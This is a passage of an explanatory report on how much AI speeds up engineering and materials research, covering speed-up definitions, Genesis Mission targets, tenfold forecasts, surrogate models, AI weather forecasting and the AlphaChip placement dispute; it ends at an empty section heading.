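# How much AI speeds up engineering and materials discovery, and how reliable forecasts of broadly faster research are

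## What it means to speed up research, and what forecasters have claimed

Research and development (R&D) is the work that turns a question or a need into new knowledge, a new material or a working product. Engineers and materials scientists have long used computers, mostly to calculate how a design or a substance would behave before anyone made it. In recent years they have also used artificial intelligence (AI) programs, which learn from data to predict the properties of a material, propose the shape of a part or choose the next experiment. Some of these programs can do a calculation in seconds that once took days. Officials, company heads and researchers have forecast that R&D as a whole will soon run twice or ten times as fast.

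A calculation is one step in a long project, though. Some forecasts are about single steps, some about whole projects, and some about the progress of an entire field.

### From idea to production

Suppose a company wants its jet engines to burn less fuel. An engine wastes less energy when it runs hotter, but the turbine blades sit in the hot gas and limit how hot it can run. The company's idea is to make the blades from an alloy that stays strong at higher temperatures.

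The next stage is the search. An alloy that may contain any of ten elements, in steps of five percent, has about ten million possible recipes, too many to make and test. The engineers must also choose among many possible shapes for the blade and the cooling channels inside it. They use simulation to narrow both sets of options. Density functional theory, the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing a material's energy from its atoms, helps them predict whether a recipe would hold together or break up into other substances. Other programs compute how air would flow through the channels. At the end of this stage the company has a candidate material, which is a composition and structure that a computer has predicted but nobody has yet made.

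After the computer work, someone has to carry out the synthesis, which is the making of a predicted material in the laboratory, and cast a prototype blade. Technicians then pull samples until they break, and hang weights on hot samples for hundreds or thousands of hours to measure how far the metal stretches. A blade that passes these tests still has to work in an engine. During systems integration, the joining of separately designed parts into a working product, the team may learn that the new alloy is heavier and overloads the disk that holds the blades. At several points engineers also do verification, checking that a design or product meets its specification.

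A material or part must then pass qualification, the tests and approvals required before anyone may use it in a product. The last stage is production, where a foundry has to cast thousands of blades at an acceptable price without scrapping too many.

Real projects move back and forth between these stages, and many stop partway. A failed test sends the team back to the search, and a problem in the foundry can send it back further. The US Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of research challenges for AI, describes the gap between discovery and a commercial product, the "valley of death", as the biggest challenge in industrial manufacturing.

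### Tasks, projects and fields

A task speed-up is how many times faster a team does one step of research than it would with a stated older method. If simulating a blade took ten days and now takes one, the task speed-up is ten. A project speed-up is how many times faster a team finishes the whole project, from question to working product. It can stay close to one even when a task speed-up runs into the thousands, because a step that stays slow, called a bottleneck, limits how much faster the whole project can go.

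A field speed-up is how many times faster a whole area of technology improves on a chosen measure of progress. For jet engines, the measure could be the fuel burned per passenger or the highest temperature a blade survives, and these can improve at different rates. A field can speed up even if each project takes as long as before, provided more projects run at the same time.

Each of these numbers is meaningful only with a baseline, the method, person or tool that the speed-up is measured against. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from a Washington policy institute, describes a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years. Compared with the student, the robot is more than 180 times as fast. Compared with an older automated bench that ran 43 experiments a day, the robot, which ran 86 a day, would be twice as fast. The student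 also spends much of those four years reading, planning, repairing equipment and writing, so the larger number compares a machine that only runs experiments with a person who does other work too.

Speed is also separate from cost. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* describes a nuclear reactor challenge in the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to advance science with AI. The challenge aims for a schedule twice as fast and operating costs more than 50% lower, and a reactor builder could meet either target without the other.

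The number of results is easier to confuse with speed. Another challenge on the Department of Energy list is to halve the time it takes to bring a new drug to patients, within ten years, "doubling the number" of drug treatments. The doubling needs more than the halving. In a steady state,

projects finished per year = projects under way ÷ years per project.

Suppose a drug industry starts ten projects a year, each takes ten years and, for simplicity, all succeed. It has 100 projects under way and finishes ten a year. If each project now takes five years and the industry still starts ten a year, the number under way falls to 50. Each drug arrives sooner, but after a one-off burst of early finishes, the industry again produces ten a year. To produce twenty a year, it must also start twenty projects a year.

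One Genesis project, GridFM 2.0, aims to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). The number of scenarios doesn't show how many resemble what the real grid might do, and those are the ones that help a grid planner.

### Forecasts about tasks and projects

The most modest of the prominent forecasts covers only individual research tasks. In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which extended existing trends in computing power, investment and test scores to the end of the decade. If those trends continued, many sciences would get AI assistants comparable to the ones programmers already had for writing code. Based on experience with those coding assistants, Epoch AI expected productivity in desk-based research tasks to rise by 10 to 20%,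 which is a task speed-up of 1.1 to 1.2.

Genesis Mission officials have given much larger figures for particular tasks. Power Magazine reported that the Department of Energy's first 26 challenges, published in February 2026, included making decisions up to 100 times faster on connecting new plants to the grid. That target covers one administrative step, whereas the aims of halving nuclear schedules and drug development times cover whole projects. Meeting those aims would require shortening tests and approvals as well as design work.

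Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the chip company Nvidia and others are building a computer replica of SPARC, a fusion reactor intended to show energy gain by 2028. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, said the replica would guide experiments after the reactor starts, with the goal of reaching energy gain within weeks or months (Rowan, 2026, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*). He compared this with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which reached energy gain nearly 20 years after its effort began. The two periods may not start at the same point, since Gil's is measured from when the reactor is running and Livermore's from when the effort began.

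The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of AI researchers, economists and other specialists. In 2025 it asked them to divide 100% probability among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer cures on its own. The average expert gave that scenario a 23% chance. The slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much, got 28%, which leaves about half for the moderate one. The rapid scenario also includes AI that writes prize-worthy novels and outdoes any human software engineer, so the 23% is not a forecast for research alone.

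### The Genesis Mission's doubling

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order put the Department of Energy, with its 17 national laboratories, in charge of a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. The White House's launch statement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, describes the mission's aims and methods but gives no numerical target. The Department of Energy (2025) gave one in its press release, promising to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", as McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*.

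Gil (2025), in *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, told a House committee that the goal of doubling productivity covers R&D in the United States, a system of about a trillion dollars a year, and that the private sector carries out nearly 70% of it. He repeated the goal in June 2026 for the country's whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Most of the work covered by the goal therefore happens in companies that the department does not run.

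Productivity is output divided by input. A laboratory that gets the same results for half the money has doubled its productivity, but its results arrive no sooner. If a field's spending and staff stay constant while its productivity doubles over ten years, the field does speed up, but it reaches twice its original pace only at the end of the decade. With steady growth of about 7.2% a year, it would make roughly 14.4 years' worth of progress at the old rate, so its average pace over the decade would be about 1.4 times the original.

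As worded, the goal could mean doubling the 2025 level of research productivity or doubling the level it would have reached by 2035 without AI. The first target is harder if productivity would otherwise keep falling, and according to CSIS, the number of researchers and the money they spend have been growing faster than the breakthroughs they produce.

There is also no agreed way to measure success. CSIS lists how to define and track research output rigorously as one of the open questions. Nextgov described the possible measures as "myriad" and reported that AI models built for science were near the top of Gil's list. IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to fund the programme once its goals are clear, urged the department to choose fewer challenges and set a quantifiable outcome for each. Some of Gil's aims do have dates. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that in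 March 2026 he named error-free quantum computers by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within ten years.

The Department of Energy reported that, by its first anniversary on 24 November 2026, the mission had launched 297 research projects across 369 institutions, obtained $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources from partners, and brought its first supercomputer into use. The list of challenges had grown from 26 to 33, and a $293 million call for proposals had drawn more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. The goal of doubling had not changed. These figures measure inputs to the mission, and most of the projects were too new to have produced much.

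Gil used the anniversary to describe an "Internet of Science" and to reject reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The closest thing to a speed-up in the first-year accounts came from Ian Buck of Nvidia, who, Rowan reported, described a project with Argonne National Laboratory that cuts the work on materials simulations, data collection and reporting from weeks to days. The project covers several consecutive tasks, but not synthesis or qualification.

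### Forecasts of tenfold progress

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the best-known forecast of a much larger gain. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that biology and medicine with AI would achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would otherwise have achieved in the next 50 to 100 (quoted in full in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*). The field would move ten times faster if 5 years of work with AI replaced 50 without it, or if 10 replaced 100. Other pairings within the same ranges give a speed-up as low as five, if 10 years replaced 50, or as high as twenty, if 5 replaced 100.

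Amodei's forecast counts from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought this could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He stresses that he means a "virtual biologist" that plans and directs experiments, rather than a better tool for analysing data.

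Amodei bases his argument for the factor of ten on a small number of discoveries. He estimates that perhaps one major new tool or technique a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. One of his examples is CRISPR, the gene-editing method. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could be used for general gene editing. The same few people tend to make such discoveries, often on small budgets, so Amodei infers that the main constraint is a shortage of talent. He thinks that with far more talent, such discoveries would come at least ten times as often, many of them in parallel.

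Amodei does not expect intelligence to remove every delay. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and he says work on hardware and materials science has similar speed limits. Data may be lacking, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits slow progress. A major project may therefore have a minimum duration that intelligence cannot shorten, although he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. His list of benefits mentions manufacturing and energy, but his tenfold figure is for biology and medicine, and he gives no number for engineering.

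He has repeated the forecast several times since. He told *60 Minutes* that AI working alongside top scientists could make medical progress ten times as fast, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (凤凰网, 2026). *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he predicted AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. In November, in a video for Anthropic's public share offering, he told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness could be things of the past in less than ten years. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called that timeline impossible.

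The later versions differ slightly from the original forecast. The essay was about the pace of a field, while the investor video was about finished cures, which must pass clinical trials. The starting point also seems to have moved. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that the 2024 timeline was conditional on powerful AI, whereas the ten years in the video, as the press reported them, run from the present.

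William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher, extend the tenfold figure to technology in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), they argue that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by a few percent a year. This has little effect on total research effort while AI's share is small. Once AI's contribution rivals that of all human researchers, the total starts to grow at something closer to the AI rate, and they think progress would then accelerate sharply even though ideas get harder to find. The forecast therefore depends on AI that can replace human researchers in all parts of their work, and on the growth continuing for some years after that.

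Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made looser claims in "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025). He reported that scientists already said they were two or three times more productive than before AI, but not how they had measured this. He expected systems that can work out novel insights in 2026 and robots that can do tasks in the real world in 2027. He also wrote that the rate of progress will be very different if AI makes it possible to do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, which would be a 10-fold or 120-fold speed-up. He gave no date for this, and was writing mainly about research on AI itself, which he expects to lead to gains elsewhere.

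| Forecast | Level | Horizon | Quantity | AI it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Task | 2030 | 10–20% more productive within desk-based tasks | Trends of 2025 continue |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2025 | Mostly project | End of 2030 | 23% chance of a scenario in which years of research take days or weeks | None; the experts weigh several scenarios |
| Genesis challenges, 2026 (Department of Energy) | Project | Ten years for drugs | Drug development time halved; reactor schedules twice as fast | No threshold stated |
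| Genesis Mission, November 2025 (Department of Energy) | All US R&D | Ten years | Productivity and impact doubled | No threshold stated |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Field: biology and medicine | 5–10 years after powerful AI | About 10 times | Smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in millions of copies |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, March 2025 | Field: technology in general | A decade, once AI rivals human research effort | About 10 times | Able to replace human researchers broadly |
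| Altman, June 2025 | Field: AI research first | None given | 10 or 120 times, as an "if" | Able to speed up its own development greatly |

Amodei's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper and Altman's largest figure all assume AI well beyond what exists in December 2026. Current models already meet some items in Amodei's definition, so the gap has narrowed since he wrote, but no system yet does the work of researchers across most fields, including laboratory work. The Genesis Mission relies on less advanced AI. The Department of Energy calls the technology "Super Intelligence", but it applies the term to tools that its projects already use, and Gil explained in the interview Rowan reported that the laboratories plan to adapt existing models with their own data and specialist knowledge. Epoch AI assumed steady improvement up to 2030, with no sudden break.

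## Faster simulation and computer-generated parts

Engineers do much of their simulation by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and temperature vary through space and time. For example, a program called a solver divides the space around a turbine blade into small cells and computes the flow from cell to cell. More cells give a more accurate answer but take longer to compute. An engineer comparing thousands of blade shapes has to repeat the calculation for each one.

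A surrogate model is trained to approximate the output of a slower physical simulation. To build one, engineers run the simulation on hundreds or thousands of shapes and store each shape with its result. They then train a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, by changing those numbers until its outputs are close to the stored results. The trained network can often estimate the result for a new shape in well under a second.

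### When a surrogate pays for itself

The training runs and the training itself cost time before anyone can ask the first useful question. The surrogate has broken even when it has saved as much solver time as it took to build:

break-even queries = (training runs × time per run + training time) ÷ (time per solver run − time per surrogate query).

If the surrogate's own running time is negligible, this equals the number of training runs plus the ratio of training time to the time of one solver run, according to *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026).

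Suppose one simulation of a blade takes an hour. Engineers run 500 simulations to generate training data, then spend 100 hours training a surrogate network that predicts the result in one second. Each query is 3,600 times faster than a simulation, but the surrogate saves time overall only after about 600 queries, because building it took 600 hours.

| New shapes to test | Solver alone | Surrogate, including its construction | Task speed-up |
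|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 hours | 600 hours | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 hours | 600 hours | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 hours | 603 hours | 17 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 hours | 628 hours | 159 |

These are computing hours. A company with enough machines could do all 500 training runs at once, so it might get its answers sooner even where the surrogate uses more hours in total.

A well-known example has almost the same proportions. In the paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, a widely used type of surrogate, each query took 0.005 seconds with the surrogate and 2.2 seconds with the solver, a 440-fold speed-up. But generating the data and training the surrogate took about 12 hours. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated that the paper's application, with 30,000 queries, took about 12 hours with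 the surrogate, including setup, and 18 without it, so the whole task was about 1.5 times faster.

They also measured the break-even point for water seeping through porous ground. With errors below 1%, the surrogate needed at least about 31,000 queries to break even, and training accounted for about 97% of the initial computation. In *KernelOnet* (2026), surrogates for some problems with a computationally demanding solver broke even sooner, after a few hundred to two thousand queries.

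The sum also holds only if the surrogate's answers are good enough to use. Training adjusts the network to match the stored examples, so it tends to do well on shapes that lie between them. For a shape unlike any of the examples, training has done little to determine the output, but the network still returns a number that looks like any other. A solver, by contrast, applies the same equations to every shape. In a test on car aerodynamics, Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, found the largest error on a relatively tall car with strong pressure changes over the hood. Such errors are a problem for design work because engineers looking for a better car often consider unusual shapes.

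### Learned interatomic potentials

Materials scientists have a similar problem at the scale of atoms. To simulate how an alloy behaves when hot, a program computes the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats this millions of times. Density functional theory can supply the forces, but its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the number of atoms makes each step about eight times slower. Older empirical potentials, which are simple formulas fitted to particular materials, are much faster but less accurate.

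A learned interatomic potential is a model that stands in for density functional theory. Researchers train it on energies and forces calculated with that theory for many small arrangements of atoms. It then estimates each atom's energy from its neighbours, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. According to *Benchmarking of Fast and Interpretable UF Machine Learning Potentials* (2026), such models come close to the theory's accuracy. Researchers also use them to screen predicted crystals for stability.

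The newest of these models have reached the speed of the old formulas. *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) presents DPA4C, a family of potentials that cover a wide range of chemical elements. The smallest runs almost twice as fast as the fastest earlier universal model, with 61% lower energy errors and 48% lower force errors. It is also 1.8 times as fast as a standard empirical potential for diamond and 2.5 times as fast for copper. The largest approaches the accuracy of a leading family of slower models at about a hundred times their speed. The DPA4C models simulated about two billion atoms on 1,024 graphics processors.

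All of these figures are relative to other potentials. The speed-up over density functional theory has no single value because it grows with the number of atoms, and nobody could run the theory on two billion atoms. The errors are measured against the theory's results, so they exclude any error in the theory itself.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting has the strongest record of any field in which learned models compete with simulation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its learned model, AIFS, into daily operation on 25 February 2025. In July it added an ensemble version, which makes many forecasts to show how uncertain the prediction is. AIFS produces a ten-day global forecast in minutes and is about 1,000 times more energy-efficient than conventional systems, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025).

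AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learned weather model, is also usually more accurate. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that its errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15% lower than those of ECMWF's physics model. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) puts the gain at 12 to 24 hours, so a six-day AIFS forecast is about as good as a physics forecast for five to five and a half days ahead. The US weather agency, NOAA, has deployed learned models too. ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that one needs up to 99.7% less computing than its conventional counterpart, but that in early tests an ensemble combining AI and physics did better than either alone.

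The largest gains are in forecasting hurricane tracks. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through early September 2026, Google DeepMind's model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official five-day track forecasts by as much as 30%. The model beat the official forecasts at most lead times for the second year in a row. In October, it correctly forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first forecast a track toward Louisiana.

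In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), Lowry, a meteorologist who has advised the Hurricane Center, said that AI models were making advances in a year that would once have taken ten or more. That would be a tenfold speed-up for the field, but it is one expert's impression of two seasons, and a new method can bring one large jump without a lasting change of pace. In Haiden and Chevallier's report, ECMWF's advisory committee noted that AIFS and several similar models had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months.

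Learned weather models are still less accurate on some measures. AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones better than the physics model but underestimates their strength, and DeepMind's model predicted the strength of Isaias less accurately than the Hurricane Center's blended forecast. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that ECMWF's uncorrected physics forecasts of wind near the ground were more accurate than those of AIFS at weather stations in all three regions studied. Several earlier studies had also found physics models better at predicting extreme events. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) that those studies compared single forecasts designed to estimate different quantities. When they compared full ensembles, the AI models were clearly better, even on record-breaking heat.

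The learned models still depend on physics models. Most of them learn from reanalysis data, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model, according to *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026). Many also take their starting conditions from the conventional system. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS with starting conditions from an upgraded physics system, its temperature errors rose by up to 20% because the input no longer matched the training data. ECMWF removed almost all of this increase by retraining the model on data from the new system, and launched the physics and AIFS upgrades together on 12 May 2026.

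Weather forecasting was unusually well suited to AI for several reasons. Forecasters already had decades of global data, so developers did not have to pay to generate training data. The task is also the same every day, since models predict the same variables from the current state of the same atmosphere. Developers can compare each forecast with the actual weather within days, so they quickly learn where a model fails. An alloy designer, by contrast, may have a few hundred test results from different laboratories and may wait months for the next one.

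### Published speed-ups under fair comparison

Claims about other kinds of flow have proved less reliable. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method.

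They checked each of the 76 papers against two rules. The first is to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A solver that is accurate to 0.01% can run far faster if the user accepts an error of 1%, so a surrogate with a 1% error should be compared with that faster version. The second rule is to use an efficient solver for the problem. Sixty of the 76 papers, or 79%, broke at least one rule.

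McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. One claimed speed-up of 80 times became a slight slowdown, and a method reported as 12 times faster was at least 35 times slower. The Fourier neural operator was still faster, but its advantage fell from about 1,000 times to 7. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited papers on simple problems in one or two dimensions, so seven in ten is not an estimate of the failure rate for the whole field.

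McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out unfavorable results. In the 76 papers, 80% of the abstracts mentioned speed or computing requirements relative to standard methods. In 60 papers on another machine learning technique, which specialists already knew was slower than standard solvers, only 8% of the abstracts did.

The review relies on its authors' own judgment of the baselines, and it leaves out weather, solid mechanics, quantum mechanics and the averaged turbulence models that car makers commonly use. Newer work has run tests in some of these areas with stronger baselines.

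Huang and Stuart's comparison favoured surrogates by ignoring the work of producing data and training. Surrogates were faster on all three problems at low to moderate accuracy, by roughly ten times for underground flow on a graphics processor and for a swirling two-dimensional fluid. Standard solvers did better at high accuracy. Doubling the training data for underground flow from 4,000 to 8,000 examples cut the surrogate's error only from 0.56% to 0.49%, whereas a finer grid can keep reducing a solver's error. For the pressure on a car's surface, the surrogate's average error was 12 to 13.5%. A standard solver reached 12% in about half an hour on 256 processor cores, and could reduce the error further. Engineers could use such a surrogate to discard poor shapes early, then check the rest with a solver.

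Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) give the most encouraging reply in *Breakeven complexity*. They counted all the computation involved and ran surrogates and solvers on the same type of processor. On simple textbook equations, surrogates needed hundreds of thousands of queries to break even. For flows around several obstacles, which take far longer to solve, they typically needed only a few thousand. On the harder flows, a coarser grid quickly ruined the solver's accuracy, so the solver could not be sped up that way. Since engineers care most about hard problems, Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic than McGreivy and Hakim.

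That seems a fair reading of the trend, but their hardest obstacle flows were still much less turbulent than the air around a car or through an engine. Refining the grid also doesn't make the underlying problem harder. When Huang and colleagues refined the grid in their groundwater test, the surrogate became slower without becoming much more accurate, and the break-even point rose from about 31,000 queries to 920,000. A coarse solver run already matched the surrogate's accuracy.

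### How software generates a part

Faster simulation helps an engineer test a shape, but someone still has to design it. In generative design, software produces shapes, layouts or structures to meet stated requirements. Topology optimisation, a common method for mechanical parts, calculates where to put material.

The engineer marks out the space the part may occupy, where it attaches and what forces act on it. The software divides that space into thousands or millions of cells and gives each cell *i* a density *ρᵢ* between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). In the standard version, it then solves this problem:

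minimise *F · u*, subject to Σ *ρᵢvᵢ* ≤ *V* and 0 ≤ *ρᵢ* ≤ 1.

Here *F* is the set of forces, *u* is how far the part moves under them, *vᵢ* is the volume of a cell and *V* is the total amount of material allowed. The objective, *F · u*, is small when the part is stiff. The constraint stops the software from filling the whole space with material.

A cell that is half metal is hard to make, so the software discourages intermediate densities. It usually sets a cell's stiffness in proportion to *ρᵢ*³, so a cell at half density uses half the material but provides only an eighth of the stiffness. The software starts with the material spread evenly, simulates the part under load, moves material from cells that contribute little to cells that contribute a lot, and repeats. After many rounds, the result is a branching shape that often looks like bone.

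Engineers have used the method since the late 1980s, and it needs no machine learning. A surrogate can replace the simulation in each round, but the search then favours any shape that the surrogate wrongly rates as good. The result also accounts only for the requirements the engineer lists. If the engineer forgets a sideways load, the software will remove the material that would have resisted it.

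### From announcement to use

The best-known generated part is a partition for the Airbus A320, the wall between the passengers and the rear galley. Airbus and the software company Autodesk unveiled it in 2015. Their software produced many layouts, analysed each and evolved new ones from the better performers, arriving at a metal lattice for 3D printing. Airbus (2016) said the partition weighed 45%, or 30 kg, less than current ones. Airbus estimated that applying the approach to the entire cabin of every A320 then on order could save up to 465,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The prototype had taken three years to develop and was undergoing crash tests for certification, according to *Concept design* (2016), a page about the project.

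A "Bionic Partition" entered service on the A320 in 2021, more than five years after the printed version was unveiled, but without the printed lattice. *Airbus installs innovative Bionic Partitions in A320s* (Gavine, 2021) describes a flat panel of carbon fibre around a honeycomb core, which the supplier Bucher developed with Airbus over more than two years. The panel had to support a cabin attendant's seat and survive a deceleration of more than 16 times gravity. Bucher said this kind of construction reduces weight by more than 30%, a smaller percentage than for the printed version. Airbus and Bucher gave no figure for design time saved.

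NASA has had quicker results with smaller parts. Ryan McClelland, an engineer at its Goddard Space Flight Center, uses commercial generative software to design brackets and mounts, which he calls evolved structures. The engineer enters the requirements, the software generates a shape, and a simulation checks it before a machine makes the part from the computer model. Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware* reports weight savings of two-thirds. Popular Science's *NASA is using AI to help design lighter parts* reports that NASA had already used the parts in designing and building balloon observatories, space weather monitors and space telescopes.

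According to Dezeen, McClelland told NASA's podcast that people might complete one design iteration every week or two, while the software completes about one a minute. A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so the software is thousands of times faster per iteration. The gain for a finished design is much smaller, because someone still has to write down the requirements, check the result and prepare it for manufacture. McClelland (2022) reported that the process cut the development of a structure from months to days, and a NASA presentation sets a goal of cutting development time and cost roughly tenfold. According to McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, an experienced user can design a simple part and check it by simulation in as little as a day, but only if the requirements are already known.

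The tenfold figure covers only the development of a structural part, while a telescope also needs optics, electronics, assembly and testing. To measure how much the software speeds up a whole project, NASA would have to compare the time from first requirements to tested hardware on similar missions with and without it. Neither the NASA accounts nor the studies of surrogates include such a comparison for a whole design cycle.

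## Chip layout and the rest of chip design

The whole design cycle is better documented for computer chips, because an industry survey has tracked since 2007 how chip projects spend their time and how often the first chip works. Chip design has also produced one of the most disputed speed-ups in engineering, which concerns macro placement, a single step late in the project.

### Macro placement

Engineers divide a large chip into blocks and lay out each block separately. A block may hold hundreds of thousands of standard cells, which are small logic circuits, and a hundred or more much larger components called macros. Most macros are memories. Engineers usually place the macros first, and software then fits the standard cells and wires around them.

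A good placement keeps total wire length low, because signals take more time and energy to travel along long wires. It also avoids congestion, which occurs when too many wires have to cross the same area, and high density, which leaves no room for the extra cells that later steps add. These aims conflict, because packing connected macros close together shortens the wires but raises density and congestion.

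Ariane, an open-source processor that both sides of the dispute have used as a test, has 133 macros of equal size. Even if the 133 positions were fixed in advance, there would be 133 × 132 × ... × 1 ways to assign the macros to them, or about 10²²⁶. No computer can try them all, so placement programs look for a good arrangement without proving that it is the best.

Simulated annealing is an old way to do this. The program starts with some arrangement and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout. It also keeps some that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent arrangement, but it keeps fewer of these as the run goes on.

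### How AlphaChip works

In June 2021 Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google published a different method in *Nature*. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. They reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google later named the method AlphaChip.

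The software first divides the area of the block into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters, about 800 of them for Ariane. A neural network then places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler program positions the clusters and calculates a cost:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Each term is a scaled estimate. The weights follow advice from Google engineers and are those used in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, an outside test of the method by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues. The reward is the negative of the cost, so a lower-cost layout gets a higher reward. The network gets this reward only after it places the last macro. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely, and the process starts again with an empty grid. With the current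 default settings, a full training run covers about 51,000 layouts.

Engineers can also train the network on other blocks before the one it has to lay out, a step called pre-training. Google's team pre-trained on 20 blocks for 48 hours. They reported that on Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to produce a layout nearly as good as the pre-trained one could produce in six. That is an eightfold task speed-up over the same method without pre-training, not over a human or another program.

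### The objections and Google's reply

The first challenge came from inside Google, where another group wrote a study in 2022 claiming that properly implemented simulated annealing beat the new method. A Google committee decided the study's experiments did not support its conclusions, and the company did not publish it. In March 2022, Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager whose duties included evaluating the project. He sued, claiming he had lost his job for challenging the *Nature* paper.

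Cheng, Kahng and colleagues published the first outside test in 2023. They too found that simulated annealing and human experts did better than Google's method. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, compared the two critical studies with the *Nature* paper in a meta-analysis, which he posted in June 2023 and published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. He alleged that the *Nature* research was irreproducible and involved cherry-picking and misreporting.

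Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, denied all of this. They pointed out that Markov's article had no new data, that he had co-written the unpublished Google study without disclosing it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Their more substantial reply was to the outside test by Cheng and colleagues, who had skipped pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging a Go program that had never seen a game. Cheng's team had also used 26 programs to collect training experience instead of 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. In all four cases with published training records, the team had stopped before the network finished learning. Their test designs used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google's chips used processes below 7 nanometres.

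Google's strongest evidence is that it manufactured chips using AlphaChip's layouts. AlphaChip supplied 10 block layouts for the TPU v5e, one of Google's AI chips, then 15 for the v5p and 25 for its successor, Trillium. Google's Axion processor used seven more. Goldie and colleagues also described a May 2020 comparison in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. It also came first more often than human experts did.

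Google is very unlikely to have put inferior layouts into chips worth billions of dollars just to defend a paper, and Goldie and colleagues say that the chip team took a long time to trust the method. But the counts of layouts don't show how much better the layouts were than the alternatives, or whether they shortened the schedule. Nobody outside Google can repeat the blind comparison, because the blocks are private and licence terms prevent Google from naming the commercial programs.

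### The updated test

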